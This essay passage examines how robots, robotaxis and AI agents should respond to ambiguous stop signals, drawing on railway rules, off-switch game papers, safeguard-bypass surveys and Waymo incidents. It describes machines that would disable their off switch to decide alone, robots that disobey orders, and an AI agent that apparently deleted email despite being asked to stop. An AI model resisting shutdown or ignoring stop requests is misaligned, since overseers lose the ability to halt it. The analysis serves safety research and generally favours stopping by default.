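People who operate dangerous machines already work under similar rules. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires crane operators to obey a stop signal "irrespective of who gives it". Under the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operating Practices*, a crane operator takes other instructions only from an appointed signal person but must obey a stop signal from anyone. The federal rules in J. J. Keller's *Signals general requirements* go further and require anyone who notices a safety problem, such as a labourer who sees a frayed sling, to signal a stop.

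These rules settle who may stop a crane. They say little about unclear signals, because they assume that the operator has recognized the signal as a stop. Canada's railway rules do cover unclear signals. Transport Canada's *Signals* includes four that bear on this question:

- A crew must stop for "any object waved violently by anyone on or near the track".
- If the crew doubts what a hand signal means, or whom it is for, it must treat the signal as a stop.
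- If a train is moving under hand signals and the person giving them disappears from view, the crew must stop.
- A train that a flagman has stopped may not proceed until the flagman gives the instruction.

The second rule covers whether an ambiguous signal should stop the machine by default, at least for trains. The fourth rule would have kept Waymo's cars in place when an officer who had stopped them was briefly hidden.

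The rule about waving dates back to at least 1911, when it appeared in a Grand Trunk Railway rule book reproduced by DCNRHS (2021), a railway historical society. On a railway forum, edblysard (2005) quotes a nearly identical American version. Railways have kept the rule for more than a century even though stopping a loaded train is slow and expensive.

However, few people wave something violently beside a railway track unless there is an emergency, whereas people on a pavement wave to friends, hail buses and brush away flies. The railway rule about doubtful signals also comes from a setting where trained staff give most of the signals. A robot that applied this rule to every hand movement would stop much more often than a train does.

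Stopping for every ambiguous signal may still be practical. Suppose a delivery robot passes 200 people an hour and one in twenty makes a movement that could mean "stop". If it pauses for 15 seconds each time, it loses two and a half minutes an hour, or about 4% of its time. If it has to wait two minutes each time for remote staff to release it, it loses a third of its time. For a slow robot, the disruption from stopping by default therefore depends mostly on how easily it can start again.

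### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gives a mathematical argument for letting people stop a machine. In its model, a robot is considering an action but uncertain how good the action would be for its owner. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the owner decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose a home robot is about to throw away some papers. It estimates an 80% chance that they are rubbish and a 20% chance that they are important. Throwing them away is worth 10 to the owner if they are rubbish and −20 if they are important.

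| The robot's choice | Papers are rubbish (80%) | Papers are important (20%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw them away at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the owner decide | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Letting the owner decide is best because the owner blocks the action only when it would be harmful. The robot is serving the owner's interests, so it loses nothing by being stopped in those cases. In general, the advantage of letting the owner decide is

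Δ = E[*π*(*U*) *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here *U* is the value of the action to the owner, *π*(*U*) is the probability that the owner lets it go ahead, and E is the average over what the robot considers possible. In the example, Δ is 8 − 4 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the owner always chooses correctly, Δ is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for the owner.

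Real people make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer a fraction *e* of the time, letting them decide is worth 8 − 12*e*, which is better than acting at once only if *e* is below one third. This limit is much lower for a more confident robot. If it were 99% sure that the papers were rubbish, it should ask only if the owner is wrong less than 2% of the time, so an overconfident robot would have little reason to let anyone stop it.

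The same calculation applies if the owner never errs but the robot sometimes misreads the answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot gains nothing by letting a random event such as lightning switch it off, because lightning is unrelated to what the owner wants. If a recognizer mistakes someone scratching their head for a raised palm, some stops are random in the same way. In the example, though, the robot could misread nearly a third of the answers and still do better by asking.

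Some people are poor judges of when to stop a machine. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. In its model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which may not hold for someone who is panicking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticizes a later version of the game for representing an irrational person as someone who chooses what is worst for them. A frightened pedestrian may signal late or clumsily, but rarely wants the opposite of what the signal suggests.

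The game shows why a robot should give a person the chance to decide, but a robot that sees a half-raised hand doesn't know whether the person has decided anything. The game therefore supports pausing long enough to find out, but not staying still indefinitely. The result also assumes that the owner loses nothing by being asked. If answering the robot's question left the owner worse off by more than 4 in the example, the robot would do better to throw the papers away, even though that would be a bad mistake one time in five.

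### When deferring is not best

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what a robot loses by following every order. In its model, a person who sometimes chooses badly gives a series of orders, and the robot learns from them what the person values. The paper proves that a robot that makes the best use of this information does at least as well as a blindly obedient one, and does better if the person is not perfectly rational. It has to disobey sometimes to gain that advantage. For instance, a self-driving car should give way when its owner takes the wheel because the car is going too fast in snow, but it should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

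This proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of the person. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose models left out some things the person cared about. These robots obeyed less often than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots whose models included irrelevant considerations still did better than the obedient one.

The first kind of error is more worrying for stop signals. A car that sees a raised palm, finds no hazard and drives on relies on its sensors to detect everything the signaller could be concerned about. Milli and colleagues suggest testing this kind of assumption by having the robot obey a fixed number of early orders (ten in their simulation) and check whether its own model would have led it to do the same. If its model's choices often differ from the orders, the model is probably missing something, and the robot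 should keep obeying. A car could similarly stop for every unclear palm in its first months and record how often there turned out to be a hazard it had not detected.

They conclude that robots should eventually judge for themselves which orders to follow, but that for now designers should make sure robots err on the side of obedience. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) put more weight on machines judging for themselves. They argue that a machine that always does what people ask may be unsafe as well as less useful, though they accept that machines are sometimes wrong to refuse. Both papers are about orders in general, but an order to stop is usually the safest kind to obey by mistake.

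*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives a different reason not to defer. The owner in the original game knows everything the robot knows, but in this version each side has information the other lacks, so deferring can be a mistake even if the owner is perfectly rational.

Their example is an assistant that has to run a program to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the program suits the older or the newer version. All four combinations are equally likely.

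| | Program for the older version | Program for the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer has version 1.0** | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Computer has version 2.0** | −1 (nothing is deleted) | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average of 3 and −5 is negative. A user with version 2.0 should agree, which gives an overall average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs the older program without asking and asks only about the newer one, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Always asking is worse because a user with version 1.0 can't see which program it is, and so blocks the older one even though it suits that computer.

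A car's sensors may likewise detect a lorry close behind when a pedestrian signals the car to stop. But in the assistant example, the best policy allows action without approval only because a mistake would do little harm. If running the older program on version 2.0 caused a loss of more than 3, the best policy would be to discard that program and still ask about the newer one, so the assistant would never run anything without approval. A robot that could injure someone is closer to this case.

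Garber and colleagues proved that if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, always deferring is again among the best policies. Smaller improvements in communication can have the opposite effect. In a variant of the example, giving the user more detail about the operating system made it best for the assistant to ask less often. A robot that can say only "stopping for you" can't share everything it has observed, so the proof doesn't guarantee that it should always defer.

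A machine that can learn elsewhere what a person's stop signal would tell it may prefer to disable its off switch, investigate and then decide alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised this limitation themselves, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) draws attention to it. A car that sees a raised palm and keeps driving while it looks for a hazard is doing a mild version of this. Slowing down while it looks would preserve the signaller's chance to stop it.

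### Three objections to stopping by default

Stopping can be dangerous. A humanoid can fall when its power goes off, and another car may hit one that halts on a freeway. For most machines, this is a reason to stop in a safer way, such as kneeling or pulling over. The federal crane rules allow for this by requiring operators to "safely stop". The danger is a stronger objection to stopping by default when every kind of stop does harm, as when a surgical robot is sealing a bleeding vessel. A stranger may also stop a robotaxi to threaten its passenger. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that vandals attacked a Waymo and left the passenger helpless. This risk is a reason to limit how long a stranger can keep a car stopped.

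**People disable safeguards that get in their way.** DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey that German accident insurers ran from 2020 to 2022. The 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals, estimated on average that workers bypass safeguards on 27.2% of machines. On 10% of machines the bypass was permanent, which also endangers people who don't know about it. About a quarter of respondents knew of an accident caused by a bypass at a company they worked for or supervised.

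In an earlier German study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) found an even higher rate. They questioned about 1,000 experts and examined about 200 machines. According to DGUV, the experts estimated that tampering affected at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. The lower rate in the newer survey may reflect a real decline, and 57.3% of its respondents thought tampering had become less common over the previous decade. But both rates are estimates, and the two groups of respondents may have differed.

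Workers typically bypass a safeguard when it slows a task down or prevents them from finishing it, so they might also disable one that stops a robot too often. The respondents most often mentioned clearing faults (63.3%), followed by setting up machines and repairing them. DGUV also warns that workers who bypass a safeguard for a rare task don't always restore it afterwards. Staff who switched off a gesture recognizer to get a robot through a crowd might likewise forget to switch it back on.

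The survey also suggests how to avoid this. Only 14.9% of respondents thought that workers frequently or permanently bypassed protective devices such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats, compared with 45.4% for movable guards. DGUV explains that people generally find the devices less of a hindrance. A gesture recognizer is more like a light barrier than a movable guard, since it does nothing until it detects something, but it would lose this advantage if it stopped the robot every minute. Respondents most often chose smarter safeguards, such as cameras that can tell people from machinery, as a way to prevent tampering (72.4%), followed by a clear commitment from management (66.9%).

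**A fleet of cars can block traffic if many of them stop at once.** In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and some Waymos waited at dark junctions for a response from remote staff. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed.

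*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the 829 cars in the area stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions, or about twice per car. In 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both refer to more than 1,500 robotaxis, but they seem to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars.

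The delays were still serious. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transit vehicle for 41. One obstructed fire crews on their way to the substation fire that had caused the power cut. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline for first responders, mostly on hold.

The cars stopped because traffic lights were dark, not because they obeyed too many hand signals, so the case is evidence against having many machines stop and ask the same small group of people. Ambiguous gestures usually affect one car at a time, which makes a similar backlog less likely but still possible. During the power cut, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, so the cars had more human signals to interpret when remote staff had the least time to help.

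Stopping by default can also cause problems when a machine is already blocking someone. According to SFMTA, a fire crew that finds a robotaxi in its way may first try to direct it with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's exterior microphone, and finally move the car themselves. If a stationary car treated every unclear gesture as "stop", it would keep blocking the crew. Stopping by default makes sense for a moving machine, but one that is already standing in the way needs to find out quickly whether a gesture means "stay" or "go".

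Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". That is a sensible response to power cuts, but other events can also stop many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens became stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, several got stuck at flooded streets and Waymo paused its San Francisco service (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

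Even two stopped cars can block traffic, without a citywide emergency. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports that a driver spent 50 minutes behind two stationary Waymos in 2026 and sat through ten green lights before calling 911. Whatever had stopped the cars, a green light didn't get them moving again. A machine that stops by default needs a way to end the stop that doesn't depend on a stranger calling the police.

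These blockages need to be weighed against the injuries that cautious driving prevents. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) notes that, by Waymo's own data, its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. People see blocked roads but not the crashes that were prevented, so public complaints will tend to overstate the harm of stopping relative to its benefit.

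### Four policies compared

A machine that sees an ambiguous signal could always stop, stop only if the probability that somebody wants it to is above its stopping threshold, slow down and ask, or continue unless it is certain. Three cases show how these policies differ:

- A home robot is vacuuming near a vase when its owner, who is on the phone, raises a palm.
- A robotaxi is driving down a city street when a man on the kerb raises an arm, probably to hail a cab.
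- A surgical robot is sealing a bleeding vessel when somebody in the room says "hold on", probably to a colleague.

The values below are assumptions. In each column, a needless stop counts as one unit of harm, so the numbers are not comparable between machines.

| Assumption | Home robot | Robotaxi | Surgical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the person wants a stop | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Harm from a missed stop | 20 | 100 | 2 |
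| Harm from slowing and asking if the person wants a stop | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Harm from slowing and asking if they don't | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the expected harm of each policy:

| Policy | Home robot | Robotaxi | Surgical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Stop above a threshold | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Slow and ask | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
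| Continue unless certain | 6.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

The home robot should stop, since a pause does little harm and a question would interrupt the phone call. The robotaxi should slow down, look again and ask through a loudspeaker once it is close enough. The surgical robot should finish sealing the vessel.

These results depend on the situation as well as the machine. If the man's gesture were clearer and the chance that he wanted a stop were 20%, the robotaxi should stop fully, because the expected loss would be 0.80 for stopping and 1.08 for slowing.

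The threshold policy looks good in the table partly because the calculation assumes that the machine's probabilities are right. Suppose the robotaxi's software put the chance that the man wants a stop at 0.5% when it is really 5%. Because 0.5% is below the car's threshold of about 1%, the car would carry on, and the expected harm would be 5.00 instead of the 0.95 from stopping. Always stopping doesn't depend on the estimate, which is the best argument for making stopping, or at least slowing, the default, particularly for new machines whose probabilities nobody has checked against real use. Milli and colleagues give a similar reason for erring on the side of obedience.

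Each of the first three policies has supporters. Canada's railway rules follow the first, requiring crews to stop for any doubtful hand signal. Milli and colleagues eventually want a robot that judges which orders to follow, which is closest to the second policy, though they would begin nearer the first. Two recent papers favour versions of the third. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps and describes a machine that learns to ask when the risk is high and to act alone when it is low. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a robot that allows for human mistakes and so has a reason to ask people to confirm what they want. Waymo's cars used a version of this policy at dark traffic lights, and its failure there shows that asking works only if somebody has time to answer.

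None of these works defends a general policy of continuing unless the machine is certain it has been asked to stop, but some machines behave that way because of how their developers defined a stop command. The robot arm that halts at "STOP" is one example, and the OpenClaw agent that deleted Yue's email was apparently another. Their developers had good reasons to avoid false triggers, but in effect they also chose to have the machine continue when someone asked it to stop in any other way.
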